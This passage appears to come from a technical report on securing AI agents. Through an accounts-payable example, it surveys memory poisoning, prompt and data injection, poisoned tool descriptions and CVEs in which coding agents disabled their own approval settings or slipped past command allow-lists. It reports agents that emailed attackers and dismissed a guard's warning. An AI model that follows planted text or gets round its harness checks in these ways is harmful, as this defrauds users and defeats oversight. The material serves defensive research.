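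The researchers had earlier obtained a transfer by asking for one in a reply on X. They stopped that attack by marking outside text as untrusted data. But the marking failed if the owner had recently made a legitimate transfer, because the agent then had a similar, successful transaction in its history, and a false history works the same way.

CrAIBench, a benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks, compares how often models follow instructions planted in tool results and instructions planted in memory. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models tested, almost never followed those in tool results but followed those in memory in 55.1% of cases. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. The benchmark puts the false memory directly into the model's input, so its rates for memory attacks apply only once an attacker has got the false memory saved.

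MINJA, a 2025 memory injection attack, can be carried out by an ordinary user of an agent that shares its memory among users. The attacker asks normal-looking questions that include false reasoning, then gradually shortens them until the agent supplies the reasoning itself and saves it to memory as an example. In the reported tests, over 95% of injections succeeded, and the attack reached its goal over 70% of the time on most datasets.

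Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, questioned whether memory poisoning would work as well on an agent that people had been using for a while. They tested a hospital agent that answers questions about patients, trying to make it return one patient's data in place of another's. The attacker sent two poisoned queries, and the team repeated the test with 50 different wordings. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the patient in question, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0% respectively.

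The reason may be specific to this agent, which retrieved the stored queries that needed the fewest single-character edits to match the new one. A doctor's question contains only the first patient's number, while the poisoned records contain both patients' numbers, so the legitimate records are a closer match. Doubling the number of poisoned queries made little difference.

This result is a good reason not to apply MINJA's original figures to an agent with a well-used memory, but it is only weak evidence that such an agent is safe, since it rests on one pair of patients, six records and two small models. MemMorph succeeded against a memory containing 300 legitimate records, partly because its attacker optimised the planted records to match likely queries. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but a full memory evidently doesn't protect an agent from an attacker who has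 prepared for it.

### Attackers who can only send something

Most people who would like to defraud the accounts agent can only send it invoices and emails, not log in to it or edit its database. Dash and colleagues assume such an attacker, who knows only what is in the public documentation. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, on 3,240 cases covering files, web pages, email and other ordinary work. After each session, they checked whether the attacker's planted claim was in memory. If it was, they started a new session with a related request and checked whether the claim influenced the agent.

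OpenClaw stored the claim in 34% of cases on average, and a stored claim influenced it 17% of the time. HERMES stored the claim in 67% of cases, and a stored claim influenced it 65% of the time. The chance that an attack both stores a claim and influences the agent is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging.

Since both agents used the same model, the difference comes from the software around it. HERMES saves more readily and summarises its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also puts the stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves stored memory only when it calls a search tool. The gap is widest for false statements with no instruction in them, of which OpenClaw stored 8% and HERMES 65%. The results cover only one model. For email, chat and web pages,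 the researchers gave the agent the text in a labelled block, which is simpler than a real mailbox.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a situation closer to the accounts agent's. Their attacker sends an email or a calendar invitation, for example one claiming that a colleague's address has changed, and waits for the user to write to that colleague. They loaded each memory with a simulated working week, then ran 16 such scenarios on five memory systems and four models. About 98% of the attacks were stored in memory, and about 60% later changed what the agent did.

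The first rate was 98% mainly because most of these systems keep every interaction in some form. The two exceptions rewrite their input before saving it, which sometimes removed the false claim. The 60% rate is more informative. It was lowest for a system that treats its memories as examples of earlier work, not as facts.

Filters for injected instructions are of limited use here. When Torres and colleagues asked a model to look for injections in their emails, it caught 85% of those written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite requests or statements of fact.

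### Storing a false record and acting on it

A tester who checks only an agent's memory will overstate the damage, because the agent may not act on every false record. Checking only the agent's actions may miss a false record that it would act on after a particular request. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measured memory and actions separately on 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

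The attacker in this study can place one or two documents in a company's document collection, but can't change the agent's prompts, tools or memory. The documents are written to look like compliance rules and require the agent to forward outgoing email to an "auditor". Each run has four sessions. In the first, the user asks the agent to find the company's compliance rules and save them. The next two sessions are ordinary, and in the fourth the user asks for a draft of a project update. The harness wipes the conversation after each session but keeps the agent's memory.

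Seven of the 29 models emailed the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, and another eleven did so in some runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never emailed the attacker in 40 runs each, although the attacker's address was in their memory in most of those runs.

Those three models scored zero in the first test because they had little opportunity to copy in the attacker. The user had asked only for a draft, so they sent hardly any email. Leong then ran 20 more trials on each model, in which the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send the message. GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in all 20 trials, GPT-5.6-sol in five and Haiku 4.5 in six.

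The attack's success also varied with what the model saved to memory. In the follow-up, GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5 together stored the forwarding rule as a plain instruction in 17 runs, and 11 of those ended with an email to the attacker. In the other 23 runs, they stored a warning, a note to verify the rule, or nothing about the address, and none ended with an email to the attacker. The numbers are small, and this is only a correlation because the models chose the wording themselves. Several other Anthropic models saved the address only inside a security warning. A test that only searches the memory for the attacker's address would count those as successful attacks.

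The study's setup favours the attacker because the user asks the agent to save compliance rules and two of the three documents in the collection are malicious. The percentages don't predict how often this would happen in an office. An earlier version of the study had a bug that discarded the attacker's rule before storage. GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it.

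### Settings, shared documents and tool descriptions

In August 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, that let the agent change its own permissions (CVE-2025-53773). Microsoft's advisory classifies the flaw as command injection. Johann Rehberger, one of the researchers who reported it, showed that Copilot could edit files in the user's project without asking, including the file that held the editor's settings. Text planted in the project led Copilot to add a line to that file that turned off the user's confirmation of tool calls, so it could then run commands without approval. The attacker only had to get the agent to read the planted text. The code for the confirmation step worked correctly, but the agent could change the setting that controlled it.

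*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks of live tests on OpenClaw agents. In one test, a person persuaded an agent he did not own to write a "constitution" with him and keep a link to it in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where he could still edit it. He later added "holidays" on which the agent should behave in particular ways, and the agent followed them, even trying to get other agents to shut down. He had no access to the agent's memory, only a chat account and the right to edit one document. The memory file would have shown the same link before and after his edits, so a harness that has to rely on an outside document should store a copy of the approved text.

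Tool descriptions from someone else's server create a similar problem, because all the descriptions are in the context together and each can influence how the model uses the other tools. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, assume an attacker who controls the descriptions of some unimportant tools, for example by running the server that offers them, but not what any tool does. They altered about 40% of the descriptions in AgentDojo's simulated tasks so that GPT-4o would first call a sensitive tool, such as the one that sends money. The attack can work even if the agent never calls a tool with an altered description. The agent still completed most of its ordinary tasks, so its user might not notice the attack. Its success rate remained relatively high against five existing defences.

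A harness can at least detect such a change. It can save each tool's description when a person approves the tool, and refuse to load a changed description until someone has looked at it. This doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start, and the same applies to a skill.

### Write permissions and separate memories

The simplest protection is to remove write access that the agent doesn't need. The accounts agent has to read the supplier table, but it could submit account number changes to a queue for an administrator to enter. Its settings should be stored where none of its tools can write, which would have prevented the attack on Copilot. For memories that the agent has to write, the difference between OpenClaw and HERMES suggests that a narrower policy on what to save helps, although the agent will also fail to remember some useful things.

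Keeping a separate memory for each user would have stopped the attack that began on Discord and ended on X, but it isn't an option in systems whose users need to share information. The hospital agent pools its memory so that staff benefit from each other's queries, and every clerk in the accounts office needs the same supplier table. Separation also doesn't protect a user whose own mailbox receives the false message, as in all of Torres and colleagues' scenarios.

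### Authentication codes and version counters

A *message authentication code* (MAC) lets a program detect changes to stored data. It is a short value computed from the data and a secret key. Anyone who has the key can compute the code, and anyone who doesn't can do little better than guess. The accounts harness could store one with each supplier record:

`t = MAC_k(record, author, version)`

Here `k` is the key, `record` contains the supplier's number and bank account, `author` is whoever made the last change, and `version` increases by one with every change. Suppose an administrator has entered account A for supplier 114, as version 7. The harness stores the row together with

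`t_7 = MAC_k((114, A), administrator, 7)`

Before each payment, the harness recomputes the code from the row and compares it with the stored one. If an attacker has changed account A to account B in the database, the harness computes `MAC_k((114, B), administrator, 7)`. This doesn't match `t_7`, so the harness refuses to pay. The attacker can't compute a matching code because he doesn't have `k`. If the code is 128 bits long, a single guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being correct.

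This works only if neither the database nor the agent's tools can access the key. An agent that can read the key from a file could be tricked into signing anything. The record must also include the supplier's number, or the attacker could copy another supplier's account, with its valid code, into row 114.

The code does not show whether a record is current. Suppose supplier 114 moves from account A to account C, and the administrator records the change as version 8. Someone who still controls account A, perhaps a former employee of the supplier, has kept a copy of the old row and gets access to the database. He puts the old row back, including its code `t_7`. The harness recomputes the code and it matches, because the harness produced `t_7` for exactly this row. The version number in the row does not reveal the replacement either, since 7 is the correct number for the old row.

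To catch this *replay*, the harness needs a separate record showing that the current version is 8. It can keep a counter for each supplier and reject any row whose version differs from the counter. The attacker must not be able to change the counter. If it is in the same database, he can set it back to 7 along with the row, or restore both from an old backup. Keeping the counter in a separate service that can only increase it would prevent this. The counter also reveals a deleted row, because it still shows version 8 for a record that is no longer there.

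Neither measure stops an agent that saves a false record itself. Suppose a fraudster emails the agent to say that supplier 114 now uses account B, and the agent calls the harness's function for updating suppliers. The harness raises the counter to 9 and stores the new row with

`t_9 = MAC_k((114, B), accounts agent, 9)`

At the next payment, the code matches and the version is current, so the money goes to the fraudster. A valid code shows that the harness wrote the row and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the supplier owns account B. The ElizaOS message from Discord, MINJA's examples and the emails of Torres and colleagues would all pass this check, because the agent's own software made the entries.

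The author field can help if the harness uses it, for instance by paying only into accounts that an administrator entered. The harness would then reject version 9. This works only if the author's name comes from the login behind the request. Even then, if the agent runs under the administrator's login, the harness will record the fraudster's change as the administrator's, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

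### Provenance, review and rollback

The agent wrote version 9, but the account number came from an email. A *provenance record* also stores that origin: the message, the verified sender if there is one, and the date. Dash and colleagues recommend such records, and write that current systems have no robust way to track where a memory came from. With such a record, the accounts harness could hold any account number from outside until someone has confirmed it by calling the supplier on a known phone number. Following a value through the later steps of a task requires more machinery. Summaries are a weak point, because the model may blend an email with the clerk's own words. A cautious design would give the summary the same status as its least trusted source.

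Someone or something then has to use this information to decide what may stay in memory. Torres and colleagues propose AM-Sentry, in which a model scores each candidate record and a formula decides. The middle of its three settings computes

`U = 0.6u + 0.4r`

`V = t × (1 − o)`

where `u` is the record's usefulness, `r` its reliability, `o` how well the source is identified, and `t` a score for the type of record (not the authentication code above). All are between 0 and 1. The record gets in if `U` is above 0.4 and `V` is below 0.6. Instructions have a `t` of 1.0, but contact details have only 0.1 and facts 0. The highest possible `V` for a change of contact details is therefore 0.1, even if the sender is completely unknown, and an essential but wholly unreliable one scores `U = 0.6`. If the judging model classes a new bank account as contact information, this setting lets the fraudster's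 message in.

The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that checks the first for signs of tampering. It cut the share of attacks that reached memory to 15% on average for three of the models, but with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge it still admitted 77%. Adding a second check at retrieval brought successful attacks below 12%, or 20% for Llama. Torres and colleagues didn't test the defense against attackers who knew about it. A person can review changes for the accounts agent, since suppliers seldom change banks, but nobody could review every note that a busy assistant saves.

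If a false record gets through anyway, the company needs to be able to undo it. The harness should keep old versions and restore one by writing its contents as a new version. To undo version 9, it would write account C again as version 10, with a new code and the administrator as author. Putting back the row for version 8 wouldn't work, because the harness would reject it as a replay.

Deleting the false record may not be enough. Leong tested a defence that removed the agent's tool for reading stored values, and it stopped the attack on eight of nine open-weight models. But in further tests some models went back to the document collection, found the original malicious document and followed that. One Mistral model did so in 39 of 40 runs. If the fraudulent email is still in the mailbox, the accounts agent may read it again and make the same change. Any payments already made have to be taken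 up with the bank, but the provenance record can help prevent a repeat because it identifies the email to remove and any other notes, plans or skills that came from it.

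## Invalid and malicious commands at the tool interface

However an attacker has misled the accounts agent, no money moves until the harness runs a call to `pay`. The harness therefore has a last chance to refuse, and it can do so without knowing anything about the email or memory behind the call. It should refuse any *invalid command*. A call can be invalid in three ways:

- *The call is malformed.* `pay(17, "soon")` has text where the amount should be.
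- *The call is well formed but forbidden now.* `pay(17, 7000)` has to wait until a person approves it, after which the same call is fine.
- *An argument carries further commands.* Suppose the company adds a third argument to `pay`, a reference for the bank statement, and the tool writes each payment as one line of a file for the bank. A reference containing a line break could start a new line, which the bank's software might read as another payment.

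Checking the call's form catches the malformed call, and checking current records catches the forbidden one. The line break in the reference is harder to catch because the reference is ordinary text until another program interprets it.

### From the model's text to a payment

A careful harness would handle each call to `pay` in five steps.

1. *Parse.* It turns the model's text into a function name and arguments, and refuses any function that this session may not use.
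2. *Check types and ranges.* The supplier number must be a whole number, and the amount must be above zero.
3. *Check permission.* The clerk's session must have the right to make payments, and the payee must be in the table of approved suppliers.
4. *Check the current state.* A payment above 5,000 euros needs an approval on record.
5. *Execute.* It passes on the values it has just checked and records the payment.

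Here is what happens to five calls, if supplier 17 is in the table and supplier 99 is not:

| Call | Types and range | Permission | Current state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pay(17, -400)` | Fails: amount below zero | Not reached | Not reached | Refused |
| `pay(99, 300)` | Passes | Fails: no such supplier | Not reached | Refused |
| `pay(17, 7000)` | Passes | Passes | Fails: no approval | Held for a person |
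| `pay(17, 3500)` | Passes | Passes | Passes | Paid |
| `pay(17, 3500)` again | Passes | Passes | Passes | Paid |

The approval rule alone would not stop the negative payment, since −400 is not above 5,000. It also would not stop NaN ("not a number"), a special value that some parsers accept as a number. Checking whether NaN is above 5,000 returns false, so the harness wouldn't ask for approval. It is safer to define valid amounts, for instance as whole numbers of cents between 1 and some ceiling, and to refuse everything else.

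After the harness refuses `pay(99, 300)`, the model may try to add supplier 99 to the table, so additions should go through the same administrator's queue as changes to account numbers.

For `pay(17, 7000)`, the harness should keep the approval itself, tie it to that supplier and that amount, and let the agent use it only once. If the harness recorded only that the clerk had approved supplier 17, the agent could use that approval to pay the supplier 70,000.

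### The missing rule for two payments of 3,500

As with the clerk's two payments of 4,500 euros, no person approves these two, because the rule applies to each payment separately. The harness needs a rule about the total. Let `T` be what it has already paid supplier 17 without approval in some period, and `a` the new amount. It may pay without asking only if

`T + a ≤ 5,000`

The first payment gives 0 + 3,500 = 3,500, which passes. The second gives 3,500 + 3,500 = 7,000, so the harness stops and asks.

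If the harness handles both calls at once, `T` may still be 0 at each check, and both payments may go through. To prevent this, the harness has to add the amount to `T` before it sends the money, and subtract it if the payment fails. Negative amounts would also defeat the rule, since `pay(17, -400)` would reduce `T` and allow another 400 euros to be paid.

The length of the period is a compromise. A clerk can still get around a 30-day limit by paying the second half of an invoice on day 31, and if a supplier honestly bills 3,500 euros twice in a month, the second invoice will now need approval.

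The company could instead replace the function with `pay(invoice_id)`. The harness would read the supplier and the amount from the invoice's record, and would let the invoice's state change only from "received" to "approved" and from "approved" to "paid". No one could then pay an invoice twice or split the payment. But a supplier could still send two invoices for one job, so the company may also want a limit on total payments.

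### Checks that rely on the model's own output

Real agents have failed even at the parsing step. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found 15 security issues across eight widely used coding agents, which they left unnamed while the vendors dealt with their reports. In five of the agents, they could combine flaws so that planted text led to arbitrary commands running on the user's machine without the user's approval.

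The model provider's interface (API) and the harness can each check that a tool call names a tool the agent is allowed to use. Lee and colleagues found that the APIs of OpenAI, Google and xAI made this check but Anthropic's did not. There is no standard for which of the two is responsible, so a harness that leaves the check to the API may run tools that the user has switched off. Two of the eight agents did so, and one of them could write files even in read-only mode. These results are from 2025, and the API or the agents may have changed since, but a harness that makes the check itself does not depend on the API's check.

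The agent with the read-only mode had a similar flaw in its approval step. For each proposed command, the model filled in a field indicating whether the user had to approve it. An attacker who could influence the command could usually influence the field too. The equivalent for the accounts agent would be a call such as `pay(17, 7000, approved=true)` and a harness that accepted that value without checking it.

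Another agent let the developers of add-on tools decide whether their tools needed approval. Seven of the ten most-installed extensions that offered such tools did not require approval.

Codex CLI's sandbox had the same kind of flaw. Codex restricts file changes to a particular folder, and the model can specify a working directory for each command. According to *CVE-2025-59532* in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat the model's working directory as the folder where writing was allowed, so the model could write outside the folder it was supposed to be restricted to. The sandbox still blocked network access.

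The failure came from treating the working directory as a fact about the session, when it is part of the model's output. Version 0.39.0 bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session. It also converts the path to a standard form before checking it, because a path can appear to be inside a folder but lead out of it. Lee and colleagues found that most of their agents mishandled symbolic links, which are files that point to another location.

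A safety check can also correctly flag a command but fail to stop it. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to make six coding agents download and run a script by attacking them through an external tool that the user had connected. In one test on Claude Code, a small guard model correctly flagged the command as unsafe. But the harness passed the warning to the main model as advice, and the main model, which had read the attacker's text, dismissed it as a false alarm. The attack succeeded in seven of ten attempts on that combination of release and model.

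The attack never succeeded on a later release of Claude Code with the same main model. Xie and colleagues attribute this largely to the fact that newer releases of Claude Code and Cursor no longer put full descriptions of outside tools into the model's context. The improvement is therefore little evidence of how well either agent checks commands. Recent releases of Cline, Windsurf and Trae, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, still issued the attacker's command in every attempt. Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the agent called its command tool with that command, so the figures do not measure any resulting damage.

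### Why lists of forbidden strings fail

Coding agents are hard to protect because they usually run commands through a *shell*, a program that reads a line of text and carries it out. Certain characters in the line can join two commands, send output to a file, or insert the result of one command into another. To check a line, a harness therefore has to determine what the shell will do with it.

Lee and colleagues describe the usual procedure as follows. If the user's settings require approval, the harness splits the command line into separate commands and compares each with a list of those that may run without approval. Four of the eight agents missed some of the special characters when splitting the line, and two did not check for them. The other two asked the user whenever such a character appeared, which is crude, but the tests revealed no gaps. One agent checked only whether the name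 of an allowed command appeared anywhere in the line, even in a part that the shell would ignore.

The simplest filter is a *deny-list*, a list of what may not run. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes one that failed. CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and MS-Agent is the ModelScope project's framework for building agents. Its shell tool compared each command with a set of forbidden text patterns. Attackers could write harmful commands that matched none of the patterns, so text in a document the agent was summarising could make the agent run any command its process had permission to run. The flaw is numbered CVE-2026-2256.

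A shell offers countless ways to write the same command, through encodings, alternative syntax and text that becomes a command only when the shell expands it. MS-Agent's developers had assumed that someone could list every dangerous way of writing a command. The filter is safe only if its list blocks every harmful line, so an attacker needs just one that it misses.

When CERT/CC published the flaw on 2 March 2026, the vendor had sent it neither a patch nor a statement. CERT/CC recommends strict allow-lists, minimal permissions and a sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists versions up to v1.6.0rc1 as affected and rates the flaw's severity as medium, 6.5 out of 10. The score is a poor guide for any one company, because the damage depends on what the agent's process can access.

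### Why allow-lists of commands are not enough

An *allow-list* permits only what is on it. If `A` is the set of allowed lines, the list is safe when `A` and `H` have no line in common. If a harmless command is left off the list, the user has to give an extra approval, whereas a harmful command left off a deny-list can run. This advantage explains CERT/CC's advice. However, it is hard to keep `A` free of harmful lines when the lines go to a shell, as the example of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows.

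MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) records that in versions of Cursor before 1.3, an attacker could hide a second command inside an allowed one, using the shell's syntax for inserting a command's output. After Cursor fixed this, HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) reported another flaw, in versions from 1.3.4 up to 2.0, where the shell expanded shorthand that Cursor's checker did not understand. In both cases, the checker interpreted the command differently from the shell that ran it.

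NVD's *CVE-2026-22708* describes a flaw in Cursor before version 2.3. Certain shell built-ins, which are commands the shell carries out itself without starting another program, could run without approval even if the user had not put them on the list of allowed commands. Some of them can change *environment variables*, the named settings that programs consult when they run. An attacker who got the agent to change the right variable could alter what a trusted command did later.

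Cursor's design assumed that built-ins were harmless and that an allowed command would always do the same thing. The flaw disproved both assumptions. The effect of a line `s` also depends on the environment `e`, so a checker that looks only at `s` can approve a line that looks harmless but that `e` has made harmful. This attack targets state as much as the command, and it resembles the altered row 114 in the supplier table.

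*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) is an account by the person who found the flaw. He reported it in August 2025, and Cursor released a fix in January 2026. The agent now has to ask the user before running any command that Cursor's parser can't classify. Cursor also tells users that its allow-list is "not a security guarantee" and that bypasses are possible. Lisichkin's employer and HiddenLayer both sell security products, which is a reason to discount their more dramatic language. But Cursor changed its software in response, and its own warning is almost as blunt.

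Codex had a related problem with the list of commands it treated as safe by default. Pillar Security found that an attacker could use one of them, a Git command that users would expect only to display information. Because the command was on the list, it ran outside the sandbox and without approval. Allowing a program by name permits everything it can do, including things the list's author didn't anticipate.

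Xie and colleagues are more optimistic. They praise Claude Code for checking commands down to their subcommands, which they describe as strong protection against command injection. Checking subcommands is better than checking only program names, but their experiments did not try to fool the checker with unusual syntax, so their claim rests on how the checker works rather than on a test.

### Fixed functions with separate arguments

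A harness can avoid most of these problems by not using a shell. Instead, it can start a specific program through the operating system and pass it a list of separate arguments.

Suppose the accounts agent copies every invoice into an archive. If the harness inserts the attachment's file name into a command line and passes that line to a shell, the shell will interpret any special characters in the name, so the supplier who chose the name can change the command. Passing the name directly to the copy program as a separate argument prevents this, because no shell interprets it. Database programmers prevent SQL injection in the same way, by sending values separately from the query.

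The program that receives the arguments also interprets them, so passing them separately does not prevent every attack. Many programs treat an argument that starts with a dash as an option, so a file name could still change what the program does. This is called *argument injection*. The harness can prevent it here by replacing the supplier's file name with its own, such as `invoice-4471.pdf`. It can likewise build the bank reference from the invoice number. If the clerk needs to write the reference, the harness can restrict it to letters, digits and spaces, which excludes the line break.

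Typed arguments also make it possible to know what the agent can do. If a company has 200 suppliers and a ceiling of 5,000 euros for payments without approval, the agent can make 200 × 500,000 = 100 million different payments, counting in cents, and each pays a known supplier a known amount. A shell command of 100 printable characters can take 95^100 values, a number with 198 digits, and nobody can say in general what the shell would do with each.

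The accounts agent has few jobs, so its developers can write a function for each. Developers of coding agents can't do this without making the agents much less useful, because a programmer may need to run almost any command. For these agents, limiting what a command can reach, with a sandbox whose boundary the model can't change, is more realistic than trying to recognise every bad command.

### A valid payment for a bad reason

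Even a perfect validator would accept some fraudulent payments. Suppose supplier 17 sends an invoice for 3,200 euros for work that nobody ordered, and a sentence in the invoice leads the model to treat it as already checked by the clerk. The model proposes `pay(17, 3200)`. The harness makes the payment because the types are right, the amount is in range, the supplier is in the table, and the total is below the limit.

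An honest invoice for the same amount could lead to the same call in the same state, so the validator cannot tell the two cases apart, just as the agent cannot tell `w+` from `w-`. Stricter types or ranges would not change this.

The harness can catch a false invoice if the state includes records to check it against. For example, the company might require a purchase order and a record of delivery before it pays, both entered by someone other than the supplier. The false invoice would then fail unless the fraudster also got false entries into those records. But some bills, such as one for an emergency repair, have no purchase order. If the harness has no independent record to consult, whether the company pays the right bill depends on why the model proposed the payment, and so on the text the model read.

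## Injected text: false instructions and false data

The false invoice from supplier 17 got through because the model treated a sentence in it as if it came from the clerk. A supplier can cause this in two ways. In instruction injection, he writes an order and hopes that the model obeys it as if the clerk had given it. In data injection, he imitates a record from a system that the agent relies on. Researchers have studied instruction injection since 2022, and nearly all the examples that people have found on real websites are of this kind. Data injection is a newer subject, and some models that ignore almost every planted order still accept many imitated records.

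### From chat boxes to documents

Simon Willison wrote about prompt injection in a September 2022 post on OpenAI's GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues cite that post and a paper by Perez and Ribeiro from the same year for the basic idea that inserted text can make a model depart from its assigned objective. In 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that injection can also be indirect, with the text coming from a web page or document that an application reads rather than from the user.

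A direct attacker sees the reply and can try again, but an indirect attacker usually has to write his text before the user has asked for anything, so he must guess what the agent will be doing when it reads the text. A supplier can guess fairly well, since people usually open invoices to pay or check them. He also needs no account with the company. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that an attack may need no direct input from the user at all. If the accounts agent checked its mailbox every hour, it could read a hostile email while the clerk was away.

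If an email contains an order to pay its sender, the order enters the model's context alongside the clerk's request. Each text has a role attached, and the model has learned in training to give some roles more weight. No software enforces this, so the roles don't guarantee which text the model follows. The outcome can also depend on the wording, the model and chance.

*SPA* (2026), a proposal for securing agents that work across several queries, distinguishes two effects of such an attack. The attack can change the agent's *control flow*, meaning which tools the agent calls and in what order, or its *data flow*, so that a value from the attacker reaches a sensitive tool. For example, the accounts agent makes an unexpected call if it obeys an order to mail the supplier table to a stranger. If it obeys an order to pay 3,700 euros instead of 3,200, it makes its usual calls with one number changed.

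### What people have planted on real websites

In the same week of April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each reported finding planted instructions on live websites. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Its team first looked for stock phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches came from articles about prompt injection. The team then used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each phrase belonged to the page's subject, and checked the results by hand.

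Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners told AI systems to change their tone as a joke, or to add useful context to a summary. Others promoted their businesses or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete files, but Google thought their crude methods were unlikely to work.

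Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found a relative increase of 32% in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Two dates three months apart are also weak evidence for a trend. The archive leaves out most social media, and a web crawl doesn't cover email, which is how most attackers would reach the accounts agent.

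Forcepoint's examples are more relevant to an accounts office. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes a page with complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, hidden in a comment in its code. Another page used its metadata to steer agents towards a donation link. He reports no victims of either. Some of his other cases look less criminal than his labels suggest. He classes one as a denial-of-service attack because hidden text on a blog claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer, then requested a poem about corn. The blogger may simply not want AI systems using their work.

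Sewani infers from templates shared between sites that someone is supplying organised tools. The inference is weak, because people also copy jokes and tricks from each other. Forcepoint also has a commercial interest here, because it sells protection against these attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered both reports, noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

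Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, report the counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 as injections, on 9,676 pages (about eight in every million searched) across 285 hosts. Site operators had written 80.6% of the injections, often in technical headers that human visitors don't see. Only 220 (1.8%) came from users posting on someone else's site, the pattern closest to a fraudster writing to a company's mailbox.

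Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common template was a request for random numbers. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to expose AI visitors, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the planted text worked in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarised affected pages. Smaller models that received a page as plain text followed the planted instructions up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its structure, so that the model could distinguish a header from a paragraph, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Most of the injections were crude, and a summariser can't make payments, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often a targeted attack would succeed against an agent that can.

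All three searches started from known phrases, so they would miss injected instructions with unusual wording. They would almost certainly miss a fake record, which need not contain any instructions. The surveys are therefore not evidence that data injection is rare.

### One invoice, written two ways

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to go through the invoices in this morning's mail and pay the ones the finance director has approved. The mail tool returns each email's identifier, sender, subject and body, and an outsider controls only the subject and body. Supplier 17 has sent invoice 4471, for 3,200 euros, and the finance director has never seen it.

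In the first version, the body ends with an instruction to pay the invoice immediately, whether or not anyone has approved it. In the second, the body ends with text laid out like the start of another email in the tool's own format, with the finance director's address as the sender and a short note that she has approved invoice 4471. This body contains no instructions. The mailbox contains only one email, but the model may process the text as two.

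Choi and colleagues express the difference in two formulas:

Instruction injection: `LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))`

Data injection: `LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))`

`LLM` is the model, which takes instructions and data and produces tool calls or an answer. `I` stands for the instructions, here the system prompt and the clerk's request. `D_T` is trusted data, which the tool or the agent generates by its own logic, such as the sender field. `D_U` is untrusted data, which outsiders can write, such as the body. `D_A` is the attacker's text. `‖` means one piece of text is embedded in another, and `≈` means the two sides produce almost the same output.

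The left side is the same in both formulas because the attacker can only write in the body of his own email. The right side describes a successful attack. In the first version of the invoice, the model behaves as though the order had been in the clerk's request. In the second, it behaves as though the mail service had delivered a message from the finance director. The formulas describe the result of an attack, not how it happens, and "almost the same" has no exact measure.

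In both versions, the model proposes `pay(17, 3200)`, and the harness makes the payment because the amount is below 5,000 euros. The first version diverts the agent from the clerk's request. In the second, the agent does exactly what the clerk asked but has false information about which invoices are approved, so a safeguard that looks for instructions or for departures from the user's task has little to detect.

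For an invoice of 7,000 euros, the forged note would be useless, since the harness keeps its own record of approvals.

The supplier could also write, in his own name, that the finance director has approved the invoice, and the model might accept that too. It would then have attributed the claim to the right person but trusted him too much, whereas in data injection it gets the source wrong.

### Why a model accepts a bad delimiter

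Data injection depends on *delimiters*, the characters that mark where one piece of data ends and the next begins. In JSON, a common format for tool results, quotation marks surround each piece of text and braces surround each record. A harness also uses delimiters to mark where each tool call begins and ends.

Attackers have long used delimiters to break out of data fields. In SQL injection, a quotation mark typed into a web form can end a piece of data early, so that the database runs the rest of the input as a command. One remedy is *escaping*, in which the program puts a backslash before each quotation mark in the user's text so that the parser treats it as an ordinary character. This works because a parser follows exact rules, under which an escaped quotation mark never ends a field.

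Unlike a parser, a model has no fixed rule for where a record ends. It infers this from how the whole passage looks, and an escaped quotation mark looks much like one that ends a string. Its training text probably also included plenty of JSON that was broken, nested or quoted inside something else, where it made sense to overlook the errors. A tool can therefore escape an email's body correctly, so that any parser would find one email in the result, and the model can still respond as if there were two.

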